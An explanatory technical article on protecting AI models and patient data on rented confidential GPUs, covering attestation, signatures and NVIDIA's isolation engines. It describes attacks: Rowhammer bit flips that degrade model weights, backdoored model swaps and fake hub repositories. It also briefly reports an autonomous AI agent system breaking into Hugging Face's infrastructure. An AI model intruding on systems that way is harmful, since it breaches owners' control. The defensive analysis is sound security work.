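# Secure AI computation from end to end: combining confidential GPUs with integrity checks on models and data

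## The parties, the threats and the basic tools

Secure AI computation means running an AI model on a machine that somebody else controls, while keeping the data and the model private and being able to check what ran. It combines confidential computing with integrity checking. Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it, which disk and network encryption do not do. It relies mainly on the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or secretly alter. Integrity checking comes from software distribution and uses hashes and signatures to establish that a file is the one a named party published. An AI service may need both because its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) often come from one organisation, its data from another and its processors from a third.

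### A hospital on rented GPUs

A hospital might want a language model to draft discharge notes, the summaries doctors write when a patient goes home. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* found that models fine-tuned (trained further) and run on a hospital's own infrastructure could write clinically acceptable notes. In this example, the hospital downloads an open 70-billion-parameter model from a model hub, fine-tunes it on past notes and offers it to its clinicians.

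At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a confidential AI service on the NVIDIA H200, a GPU with 141 GB of memory. The weights would fit on one H200 but leave almost no room for the working data that a model accumulates during each request, so the hospital needs several GPUs to serve the model and more to fine-tune it. Some hospitals own enough hardware. *Automated Esophageal Cancer Staging From Free-Text Radiology Reports* describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model running on eight GPUs inside a hospital's secure environment. But *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* names the lack of local computing infrastructure as a common obstacle, and the hospital in this example rents its GPUs.

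Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties: the model owner, the data owner and the service provider that operates the machines. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret from the other two, and the data owner wants the same for inputs and outputs. The developer of an open model has already released the weights, and worries instead that somebody will pass off an altered copy under its name. The hospital is the data owner, and it becomes a model owner too once it has fine-tuned the model. Its version needs to stay secret even though the base model was public, because fine-tuned models memorise training data. According to *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, queries can extract personal details or whole passages from the training text.

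The hospital fears the machine operator most. The operator's administrators can ordinarily read a customer's memory, and so can an intruder who has taken over their accounts. The operator wants to be able to prove that it cannot see patient data, and it also has to worry about tenants who attack one another. The users are clinicians, writing about patients who never chose the system. Someone could read or alter the clinicians' questions and the answers in transit, and the clinicians must trust the hospital about which model is answering.

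The chip maker (Intel or AMD for the CPU, NVIDIA for the GPU) takes no part in the daily running of the service, but the hospital has to trust it because, as Schambach and colleagues explain, a TEE has its root of trust in the vendor's hardware instead of the operator's software. The hospital still has to trust the cloud operator to some extent, since *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the commercial offerings as "essentially collaboration products" between hardware vendors and cloud operators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list risks on the vendor's side, including malicious code planted in the vendor's source code, hardware swapped before it reaches the data centre, and theft of the keys that sign attestation reports.

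The hub sits between the developer and the hospital. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure that July. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) refers to NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face, which would put the hub and the GPU maker under one owner.

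### Five meanings of "secure"

Bursell's *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* lists six places where someone could interfere with an AI system: the datasets, the model in training, the model being deployed, the model in use, the question and the answer. Interference is only part of the hospital's problem. The word "secure" covers at least five properties, and a system can have any four of them without the fifth.

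Confidentiality means that only the agreed parties can read the data and the weights. One of the operator's administrators could breach it by copying thousands of patient notes from the serving machine's memory. The model would still be genuine, its training record accurate and its drafts as good as before. Renting a confidential virtual machine, which is a whole virtual machine inside a CPU's TEE, does not automatically prevent this. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software many clouds use to manage workloads, can open a command line inside such a machine with full privileges. Their remedy is to give decryption keys only to the application, after checking it, and to disable memory dumps.

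Integrity during execution means that the computation follows the program and the weights as loaded. A single flipped bit can break it. The Rowhammer attack reads neighbouring rows of a memory chip so rapidly that charge leaks and a stored bit flips. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out this attack on an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction switched off, and one flipped bit cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. They targeted the highest exponent bit of a weight in 16-bit floating-point format. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary small weight by 65,536, so that 0.0625 becomes 4,096. If this happened to the hospital's model after loading, the file on disk would still match its signature, but last week's evaluation would no longer apply to the model in memory. The attacker has to run code on the same GPU, and the A6000 is a workstation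 card that predates NVIDIA's confidential mode. However, error correction offers weaker protection than it once did. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that a Toronto team including the same three researchers got past it on four workstation cards in August 2026.

A different failure can occur before the model reaches the GPU, if somebody replaces the hospital's download with a backdoored copy, one trained to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. The TEE then protects the wrong model and runs it correctly. The developer's account of how it trained the original is still true of the original, and tests that don't contain the trigger give normal results. The copy lacks authenticity, the property that an artifact (a model, dataset or other file in the pipeline) is unchanged since a named party signed it.

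*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) showed how an attacker could swap a customer's model for a malicious one on Google's Vertex AI platform. Google's software built the name of a customer's default storage area from the customer's project name and region, then checked that the area existed without checking who owned it. An attacker could register the name first and receive the victim's upload. Google's service read the file about 2.5 seconds after it arrived, and Hadad's script reacted in roughly 0.8 seconds, which left enough time to make the swap. Google completed its fix in April 2026.

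A repository's name is not enough to show that its contents are genuine. The Hacker News (2026) described a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a tool that removes personal details from text and that a hospital might want to use. The publisher of the fake had copied the genuine description almost word for word and added a program that stole data from Windows machines. The page showed 244,000 downloads, but the attackers had probably generated some of these themselves, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. Unit 42, Hadad's research group at Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers could also re-register abandoned publisher names and so reach systems that fetch models by name alone.

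Provenance is a verifiable record of what an artifact was made from, by whom and by what process. If the hospital's data team fine-tunes on the wrong export, one that includes patients who had refused this use of their records, the hospital may still sign the result in good faith. The signature is valid, no outsider has seen anything, the GPUs compute correctly and the notes read well. Only a record tying the weights to that dataset would expose the mistake. Hubs publish "model cards" with information of this kind, but Gan and Ghodsi (2025) observe that there is no certain way to verify that the cards are truthful. Their system, *Sentry*, hashes and signs models and datasets on the GPU.

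Correct behaviour is a separate requirement, because a model can write a bad note even when every file is genuine, every record is accurate, and the computation is private and exact. For example, the draft discharge note for a patient with nine diagnoses might omit that the ward stopped one of her drugs. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* found that performance declined as cases became more complex, so this is the most likely of the five failures on an ordinary day. Cryptography can't prevent it, so the hospital has to test the model and have doctors read the drafts.

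### Hashes, signatures and a tree of four blocks

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte digest whether the input is a single sentence or a 140 GB model. The function must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest, and preimage-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest. A hospital that knows the correct digest of a model can then detect any change to the file by hashing its own copy and comparing the two digests.

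The hospital needs to know the right digest. If the digest is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys. The developer hashes the model and signs the digest with a private key that it never shares. The hospital hashes the copy it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The check does not prove that the holder is the developer or that the model is any good.

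Many hash functions process a file one block at a time, using the result for each block to calculate the next. This is slow for very large files because the work cannot be split up. A Merkle tree hashes each block independently, then combines the digests in pairs until one remains. This final digest, called the root, serves as the digest of the whole file.

In a small example, four blocks hold the numbers 12, 30, 45 and 71. A toy hash squares each number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Each parent digest is three times the left digest plus five times the right, again reduced to its remainder after dividing by 97. Block 1 gives 12² = 144, which leaves 47, and block 2 gives 30² = 900, which leaves 27. Their parent is 3 × 47 + 5 × 27 = 276, which leaves 82. The table shows the digests up to the root before and after someone changes block 3 from 45 to 46.

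| Digest | Computed from | Original file | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | block 1 | 47 | 47 |
| D2 | block 2 | 27 | 27 |
| D3 | block 3 | 85 | 79 (recomputed) |
| D4 | block 4 | 94 | 94 |
| D12 | D1 and D2 | 82 | 82 |
| D34 | D3 and D4 | 46 | 28 (recomputed) |
| Root | D12 and D34 | 88 | 95 (recomputed) |

Only the three digests on the path from the altered block to the root, out of seven in total, need to be recomputed. The calculation reuses the stored values of D4 and D12, so blocks 1, 2 and 4 don't have to be read again. The reduction in work grows quickly with the size of the model. With Sentry's default block size of 8,192 bytes, the hospital's 140 GB model has about 17 million blocks. Computing all the digests from scratch takes about 34 million hash computations, while updating them after a change to one block takes 26.

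The toy example also shows why real hash functions are so elaborate. A block holding 85 has the same digest as a block holding 12, because 85² also leaves a remainder of 47. An attacker could swap one for the other and the root would still be 88.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

After checking its file, the hospital must still load it into a machine that belongs to someone else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three features of a TEE: its memory is inaccessible even to the operating system's kernel, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of what code it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware in Intel's version encrypts memory with keys the host never has and detects attempts to corrupt the contents, replay old ones or move them to another address. NVIDIA's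 confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU and to its link with the CPU.

The signed proof matters because the operator's assurance is worth little. Bursell illustrates this by asking Phil, an audience member, to run a program inside a TEE. Phil says he has done so, but he could be lying, and Bursell wanted a TEE because he did not trust Phil.

Remote attestation lets the hospital check what a machine is running before trusting it with secrets. While the machine starts, the hardware and the software it has already checked record measurements, which are digests of firmware, programs and settings. The processor signs a report of these measurements with a key whose certificates lead back to the chip maker. A verifier, which may be the hospital itself or a service it trusts, checks the signature and compares each measurement with the digest it expected, called a reference value. If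 everything matches, the hospital can send the key that decrypts its weights and patient notes, a step known as key release. The guarantee holds only if the trusted computing base, meaning the hardware, firmware and software it depends on, behaves correctly. This base includes the verifying software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key service checks report signatures incorrectly, an attacker can substitute a malicious program and still receive the key.

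### From a checked file to a running model

In Bursell's simplified account, the chip hashes all the memory in use, which would include the weights. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program inside the TEE is instead a general-purpose loader that fetches the weights after it starts, so that the same program can serve many models. Unless the loader also records which weights it received, a machine running the hospital's model and one running a backdoored copy will produce the same measurements.

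Signature checking has a matching gap. Gan and Ghodsi defend against an attacker who alters an artifact at any point before it enters GPU memory, but they assume that the user's own machine, where the check runs, is secure. The hospital cannot assume this on rented hardware, where a dishonest operator could check the right file and then serve a different one. Gan and Ghodsi note that secure enclaves on the GPU could relax the assumption, and they call confidential GPUs "a promising prospect for an end-to-end secure AI computation", but they did not build the combination. Protecting whatever is inside the TEE and using signatures to identify what was received still leaves open how to bind the checked digest to the weights that produce the answers, with evidence that a hospital in another city can verify for itself.

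## How a confidential GPU isolates a computation

After the hospital's loader has fetched the model into a confidential virtual machine, the weights still have to reach the GPU. On an ordinary server, the host can read them at every point on the way. The host consists of the operator's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, which is the software that runs virtual machines. GPU confidential computing protects data on the GPU, as well as the CPU, from the host. NVIDIA introduced it with the Hopper-generation H100 GPU and keeps most of the firmware that implements it closed-source. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together how an H100 starts up and exchanges data in this mode, then tested what the host could still observe.

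### What the GPU has to keep out

A CPU's TEE treats attached devices as untrusted. This causes little trouble for a disk or a network card, because the virtual machine can encrypt data before the device stores or transmits it. But a GPU has to compute on the data, so the weights and patient notes must be unencrypted in its memory. They also travel there over PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU, which an attacker who controls the host can monitor or tamper with.

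Researchers proposed designs for confidential GPUs before NVIDIA sold one. Graviton (2018) changed the GPU's command processor, which sets up work on the chip. NVIDIA's chips were closed to outsiders, so Graviton's developers could test it only in emulation, according to Gu and colleagues. HIX (2019) changed the interconnect between CPU and GPU, but it did not protect PCIe or GPU memory against hardware attacks.

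NVIDIA's confidential mode on the H100 requires a CPU TEE such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Its threat model assumes an attacker who may control the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and may read the host's memory. The attacker may also record or alter PCIe traffic, install different firmware on the GPU, move the card from one virtual machine to another or pull it out of its slot. The threat model excludes denial of service, since an operator can always switch the machine off. It also excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the wiring or memory. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but the exclusion matters because data in GPU memory is unencrypted.

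The confidential virtual machine lies inside the boundary. It holds the data before the GPU does and can fully configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into it does not need to attack the GPU itself. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found weaknesses in SEV-SNP or TDX.

Their test server had two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100 GPUs, one of which they assigned to a confidential virtual machine. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers (the software the virtual machine uses to control the GPU), used modified libraries to monitor the closed-source components, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They could directly observe what the open-source drivers sent and received, but mostly had to infer what happened inside the GPU.

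### Starting from signed firmware

Several engines inside the GPU, separate from the cores that run the model, enforce the protection.

| Engine | Work in confidential mode | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Checks and starts the GSP's first firmware | Verifies signatures |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Agrees on a secret with the driver and manages the GPU's resources | Encrypts and decrypts |
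| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected GPU memory, produces the attestation report, checks commands and wipes freed memory | Decrypts and verifies, but cannot encrypt |
| Copy engines | Move data into and out of protected GPU memory | Encrypt and decrypt |

The FSP starts first. Its built-in boot code checks the signature on its firmware. On servers with an external security chip, that chip also checks the signature.

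The GSP's firmware comes with the driver in two parts, which the driver places in memory that the host can read and write. The driver then sends the FSP the first part's address, hashes, public key and signature. The FSP copies this part and checks the signature before allowing it to run. The first part then copies the second into GPU memory and checks it. An operator who alters the firmware in shared memory can therefore stop the GPU from starting, but cannot get the altered version to run. The signature shows only that NVIDIA issued the firmware, so the hospital needs the attestation report to learn which version is running.

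SEC2 starts last, according to an NVIDIA engineer's forum post that Gu and colleagues cite. They could not observe this step because control passes from the GSP to SEC2 inside the chip. NVIDIA has given different accounts of SEC2's role. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA staff said that the FSP sets up confidential mode and produces the attestation report, while the company's patents assign both functions to SEC2. Gu and colleagues follow the patents and suspect that NVIDIA moved these functions from one engine to the other as the design developed. They argue that which engine performs them doesn't affect security, since the user has to trust both anyway. That seems right for an attack from the host, but the distinction would matter more to someone working out what a bug in one engine's firmware could expose.

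### One secret and 44 keys

The driver and the GPU next need keys that the host doesn't have. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard protocol that lets hardware components authenticate each other and set up a secure session. The driver, inside the confidential virtual machine, opens the session, and the GSP responds. The exchange gives both sides the same master secret, from which they derive every other key.

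Gu and colleagues list 44 derived keys in the H100. Six protect traffic with the GSP: two for commands and their replies, two for memory transfers, and two for reports of memory faults. Another six protect traffic to SEC2. The remaining 32 belong to the eight copy engines. Each engine has four keys, one for each combination of transfer direction and software privilege level (operating system kernel or application), which gives 8 × 2 × 2 = 32.

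Separate keys limit what an attacker can do with captured traffic. If the host records an encrypted block leaving the GPU and sends it back in, the copy engine will fail to decrypt it with the inbound key.

Sources disagree about whether the keys come before or after attestation. Gu and colleagues traced the sequence on the H100 and found that the driver and GPU agree on the master secret while the GPU is still starting. Attestation comes afterwards, and the user then chooses whether to switch the GPU to its ready state. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the GPU releasing its session keys only after attestation succeeds. That study measured speed on a later chip and did not audit security, so the H100 trace is better evidence, at least for the H100. The hospital should assume that an encrypted link can exist before anyone has checked the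 GPU, and should have its own software complete the check before sending any weights.

### Closing the host's windows

Normally, administrators on the host can read and change a GPU's control registers and memory through address ranges called Base Address Registers (BARs). In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host's access to most of the control registers, which are in BAR0. It also blocks access to protected GPU memory, which makes up most of the card's memory.

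Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by reading all 16 MB of BAR0 in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. With the mode off, 7.94% of the fields (roughly 333,000) returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error code, and only 1,042 fields (about 0.02%) returned a non-zero value.

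The firewall hides nearly everything the host could read before. The scan can't show whether the remaining fields are harmless, because NVIDIA does not publish what most of its registers do. The host needs some of these fields to manage the card, and Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain which ones and why. A zero in the scan could come from a blocked register or from an address with no register behind it. The test program also did not try to write to the fields, only to read them.

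The operator might instead try to switch confidential mode off while the hospital's model is in memory. The mode changes only when the GPU resets. As Gu and colleagues interpret them, NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 deleting the session keys and wiping the memory before the host can access it again.

Once a compute engine, which runs the model's calculations, has accessed protected memory, the GPU hardware stops it from accessing any other memory and triggers a fault if it tries. A faulty or malicious program on the GPU therefore can't simply write patient notes into the small region that remains unprotected. Data has to leave through a copy engine, which encrypts it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, NVIDIA also restricts fine-grained timers and turns off detailed profiling in confidential mode because either could leak information about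 the protected work.

### One copy through a staging buffer

The two protected memories cannot reach each other. The GPU has no access to the virtual machine's private memory, and the firewall blocks the CPU's direct route into protected GPU memory. Data passes between them through a staging buffer, which is ordinary shared memory that the host can read. A patient note would travel like this:

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the note in private memory, using the inbound key of one copy engine and a counter that stands at, say, 41. The encryption method, AES-GCM, produces the ciphertext and a short authentication tag.
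2. The software puts the ciphertext and tag in the staging buffer.
3. The copy engine fetches them over PCIe.
4. The copy engine decrypts the note using its own counter, which also stands at 41, and checks the tag. If the tag matches, the note goes into protected GPU memory and both counters move to 42.

If the host changes one bit of the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches. The counter protects against replays of unchanged ciphertext. Suppose the host saves the encrypted note and submits it again an hour later to make the model summarise the wrong patient. The ciphertext and tag are genuine, but the copy engine's counter has advanced, so the check fails. Each channel keeps one counter for each direction, even where several channels share a copy engine and its keys.

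### What the host could still learn or change

The main design looks sound in theory, but besides bulk data, the driver and GPU exchange commands, pointers, fault reports and completion signals, often through software that NVIDIA wrote long before its GPUs had a confidential mode. Gu and colleagues identified six types of data path between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found some kind of weakness in five and could not assess the sixth.

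The clearest leak is in the commands that the driver sends to the GSP. Gu and colleagues intercepted this traffic and interpreted it using definitions of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the headers in plaintext. An attacker can easily find these headers in the machine's memory because a table of 129 addresses gives the location of every part of the command and reply queues. The table's first entry is its own address, so the host can scan memory one 4,096-byte page at a time until it finds a page that begins with that page's address. The headers show when commands are active, and a field that gives the number of queue elements in a command can sometimes reveal the command's type.

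The same headers hold the pointers that mark which command to read or write next. An attacker who changed these pointers could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands without decrypting them. Gu and colleagues confirmed the leak by dumping the memory from the hypervisor. They inferred from the memory layout that an attacker could manipulate the pointers, and say only that this may partially undermine integrity.

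Manipulation looks harder on the path for unified virtual memory, which gives the CPU and GPU a single address space and moves data between them as needed. The driver encrypts each batch of work and leaves it in the staging buffer, and a fixed command already inside protected GPU memory decrypts and launches the next batch. The driver sets up 16 such launch channels through SEC2. The channel used for this setup is the weak point because its queue pointers and completion signals are unprotected in shared memory. An attacker could redirect SEC2 to their own list of commands, but SEC2 checks a keyed signature on the commands and should reject the forgery.

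Completion signals are a bigger concern when the GPU wipes memory. When software frees a block of memory that held patient notes, the driver sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite it. The host can read these commands but can't alter them undetected. However, SEC2 cannot encrypt, so the host can tamper with the completion signal it sends back. In principle, a forged signal could lead the driver to treat the block as erased while it still held the notes. The notes would still be in protected GPU memory, which the host can't access directly, so an attacker would need a second weakness to read them.

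Two paths leaked very little. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 memory transfers through the GSP over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so someone watching the command channel might guess a transfer's size. The GPU encrypts its reports of memory faults, but a pointer that moves with each new report remains visible through BAR0. Faults are rare, and Gu and colleagues rate the risk as low.

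Gu and colleagues could not judge the path that matters most to the hospital, which runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs. CUDA carries the weights, the patient notes and the code that processes them, and its central components are closed source. By intercepting calls to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, they saw CUDA collect its keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but they could only speculate about how CUDA uses those keys for each kind of data.

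Later evidence fills part of this gap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports a trace of OpenSSL's decryption function while a B200, a GPU from the next generation, sent 8.25 GiB of data to the CPU. The trace recorded 17,505 calls that decrypted 8.44 GiB in total, more than the whole transfer, so large copies very likely travel encrypted. The trace does not show whether smaller items, such as the settings that CUDA sends with each piece of work, are also encrypted.

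None of the tests exposed a weight or a patient note. An operator could learn something from the leaks about what the GPU is doing and when, and the possible manipulations affect the order of operations more than their content. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommend that it encrypt the headers and hide the timing differences. They tested drivers from the 550 and 570 series, and NVIDIA had reached 595 by mid-2026, so some details may have changed.

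### From one GPU to a rack

When a model is spread over several NVIDIA GPUs, they constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, a fast link between GPUs, and its switches. The first confidential computing software for the H100 supported only a single GPU, and NVIDIA's *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, written in 2023, promised support for several in later releases. A later mode called Protected PCIe let one virtual machine use several H100s, but Gu and colleagues explain that it encrypts only the PCIe traffic. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted for speed. If the hospital rents H100s in this mode, it has to trust that nobody has tapped the links or switches inside the server.

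The Blackwell generation removes the need for that assumption. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists two server platforms, the HGX B200 and HGX B300, that support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes models running on eight B200s with the encryption on. NVIDIA blocks multicast in this mode, so programs that rely on a switch sending one GPU's data to several others at once need another method. An eight-GPU Blackwell server is the simplest choice for the hospital's 70-billion-parameter model, since the model would fit easily and every link between the GPUs is encrypted.

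Vera Rubin, the next generation, extends the boundary to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the design encrypts data as it moves between GPUs and CPUs. Vera is NVIDIA's own CPU, so one company now supplies both the CPU and the GPU in the TEE, whereas an H100 server paired an NVIDIA GPU with an Intel or AMD CPU. The customer has fewer vendors to trust, but a serious flaw or a stolen key at NVIDIA could compromise more of the system.

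In May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Vera Rubin was ramping into full production. This is evidence that the hardware is being produced, but the claims about its rack-wide protection come from NVIDIA, and the tests on the H100 and B200 cannot confirm them because Vera Rubin is a new design.

### Direct access to private memory

Staging buffers slow down copying and complicate the software. Programmers have to decide which items need encryption, and Gu and colleagues point out that this makes it easier to leave something unprotected, as happened with the plaintext headers. Trusted direct I/O would remove the need for these buffers by letting an approved GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly.

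Trusted I/O lets a GPU access a confidential virtual machine's private memory, but both the CPU and the GPU must support it. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Both build on the same standards: SPDM authenticates the GPU, TDISP governs how a device joins and leaves the trusted execution environment, and IDE encrypts the PCIe traffic in hardware. When the operator assigns a GPU to a confidential virtual machine, a trusted component on the CPU's side checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the GPU. If it does, the CPU's memory-access hardware lets that GPU access the virtual machine's private memory and blocks other devices.

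With direct access, the exposed headers and pointers no longer need to sit in shared memory, which should close several of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found. But a compromised GPU could then reach any private memory that the CPU has opened to it, whereas with staging buffers it receives only what the software puts there. Intel therefore requires the device to be part of the virtual machine's trusted computing base.

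Trusted direct I/O was not yet available for these GPUs in early 2026. Gu and colleagues report, citing release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver, that both Hopper and Blackwell still used only staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more planned for later versions. The B200 tests of June 2026, on a 595 driver, still used staging buffers.

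### Removing the operator's hypervisor

Confidential virtual machines run on a hypervisor that the operator controls. The TEE keeps the hypervisor from reading the data, but the customer has to accept the operator's host software and the slowdown it causes. On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal, in which the customer gets a whole physical server and runs its own operating system directly on the hardware. NVIDIA aims it at AI labs and model owners, who operate and verify the environment themselves and keep the infrastructure provider outside the trust boundary.

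This changes the division of labour between provider and customer. 林 (2026), in *NVIDIAがコンフィデンシャル・ベアメタルを発表、RubinやDSX OSで築く機密AI基盤*, explains that the provider remains responsible for power, cooling, the network, availability and the small management computer on the server's main board. The customer has to build and secure the operating system and drivers, set the attestation policy and run the service that holds the keys. All of the customer's system software therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base, and any mistake in it can expose the data. The arrangement also does not protect against a dishonest administrator on the customer's own staff.

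Some of what NVIDIA announced was still planned. 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that Google Cloud is extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use a 72-GPU Blackwell system, and that the AI company Cohere plans to build bare metal into its model-hosting service. In the same announcement, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make.

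A hospital probably has little reason to choose bare metal. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* rates it the best option for separating tenants but also the most expensive, and recommends virtual machines for most needs. 林 warns that a company without specialist engineers could struggle with patching and key management. Confidential virtual machines are easier to rent. Google Cloud offers them with its G4 GPU machines, along with a version for Kubernetes. In NVIDIA's own Kubernetes option, called Confidential Containers, each pod (a small group of programs managed as a unit) runs in its own hardware-protected environment.

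## Remote attestation and how it has been forged

The hospital has now rented a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU, but it has only the operator's word that the protections are switched on. Its key service should not release the keys to the weights and patient notes until it receives evidence from the hardware that they are. The GPU and the CPU each produce a report, backed by certificates from NVIDIA for the GPU and from Intel or AMD for the CPU.

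### How a GPU identifies itself

To attest an NVIDIA GPU, a verifier program inside the virtual machine first sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once. The GPU includes the nonce in the report it signs, which shows that the report is new. Without the nonce, the operator could save a good report, install vulnerable firmware and then replay the saved report.

The signature depends on a device identity key that NVIDIA burns into the chip's fuses during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU signs reports with a separate key pair, the attestation key, which it derives at startup from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It certifies the attestation key with the device identity key. Different firmware therefore produces a different attestation key.

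The verifier must still use a chain of five certificates to establish that the attestation key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate, which contains the public half of the attestation key, and the device identity certificate, which identifies the individual chip. The driver supplies certificates for the authority that provisioned the chip, for the GPU model and for NVIDIA's root. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. It then checks the signatures up to the root. It also asks NVIDIA's online status service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, but this check only helps once NVIDIA knows that a key has leaked.

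If the chain is valid, the verifier requests the report and checks its signature. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the measurement's type, its size and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card). The verifier uses these identifiers to download the matching reference values from NVIDIA, which publishes them in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. These files have their own certificate chain, for which the verifier again supplies the root itself.

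Finally, the verifier compares each record with the allowed values in the files. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

A match shows that the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA issued. Most of the firmware is closed source, so the hospital can't calculate the reference values itself and has to trust NVIDIA that the values describe sound code. The verifier fetches the reference values for whichever version the GPU reports, so an old release with a known flaw could still match. The hospital's policy should therefore also set a minimum version.

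### How a virtual machine identifies itself

The GPU's verifier runs inside the virtual machine, so a hospital in another city receives the result only from that machine and needs a reason to trust what it sends. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing on Kubernetes, therefore treats the CPU as the "attestation trust anchor" for a server with confidential GPUs.

On an Intel server, the evidence is called a TDX quote. Schambach and colleagues describe how the virtual machine gets one. It first requests a report of its measurements from the TDX module, the trusted firmware that manages Intel's confidential virtual machines. It then passes the report to the quoting enclave, an Intel program that runs on the host outside the virtual machine and is protected by Intel's older SGX technology. The quoting enclave signs the report with an attestation key, and the signed report is the quote.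 The provisioning certification key certifies the attestation key, and Intel's certificates cover the provisioning certification key. The hospital can check this chain and then inspect the measurements.

The hospital has more control over the reference values here than with the GPU. It chose the firmware and operating system for its virtual machine, so it can determine for itself what a correct start should look like.

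The quote also has a user-data field, which software in the virtual machine can fill with any data. The hardware signs this field without checking its contents, so a nonce or digest in it is only as reliable as the software that put it there.

### What the evidence leaves out

The table lists what the hospital would like to know and whether the standard reports contain it.

| Question | Standard evidence |
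|---|---|
| Is this a genuine NVIDIA GPU? | GPU certificate chain |
| Which firmware and settings is the GPU using, and is confidential mode on? | GPU report |
| Is this a genuine Intel CPU with current security updates? | TDX quote |
| Which firmware and operating system did the virtual machine start with? | TDX quote |
| Which application started afterwards? | None |
| Which weights and data did the application load? | None |
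| How has the operator configured the switches between the GPUs? | None |
| Which building is the server in? | None |

The attestation reports don't cover the model's weights, partly because of timing. The GPU signs its report before the user switches it to the ready state and before any model reaches its memory. A later report should not help, because it would describe the GPU's own components. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large generative models, gives the boot code, firmware and confidential mode as examples of what an H100 measures. The CPU's launch measurement likewise records the virtual machine's initial state. Loading the weights afterwards therefore changes neither the GPU's report nor the CPU's.

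The gap in switch attestation appeared when NVIDIA extended confidential mode to several GPUs. On a B300 server, the operator can divide eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and rent the groups to different customers, who share the same NVLink switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) lists what a customer can verify on such a server: the TDX evidence, the GPU's confidential mode and ready state, and the health of the links as seen from inside the virtual machine. The customer cannot yet obtain attestation of the switch-management software, its configuration or the routing tables it programs. If the hospital rented four GPUs and a stranger rented the other four, the hospital would have no signed proof that the switches kept the two groups apart. Encryption on the links should limit the damage from a wrong route, but the hospital would have to rely on it alone.

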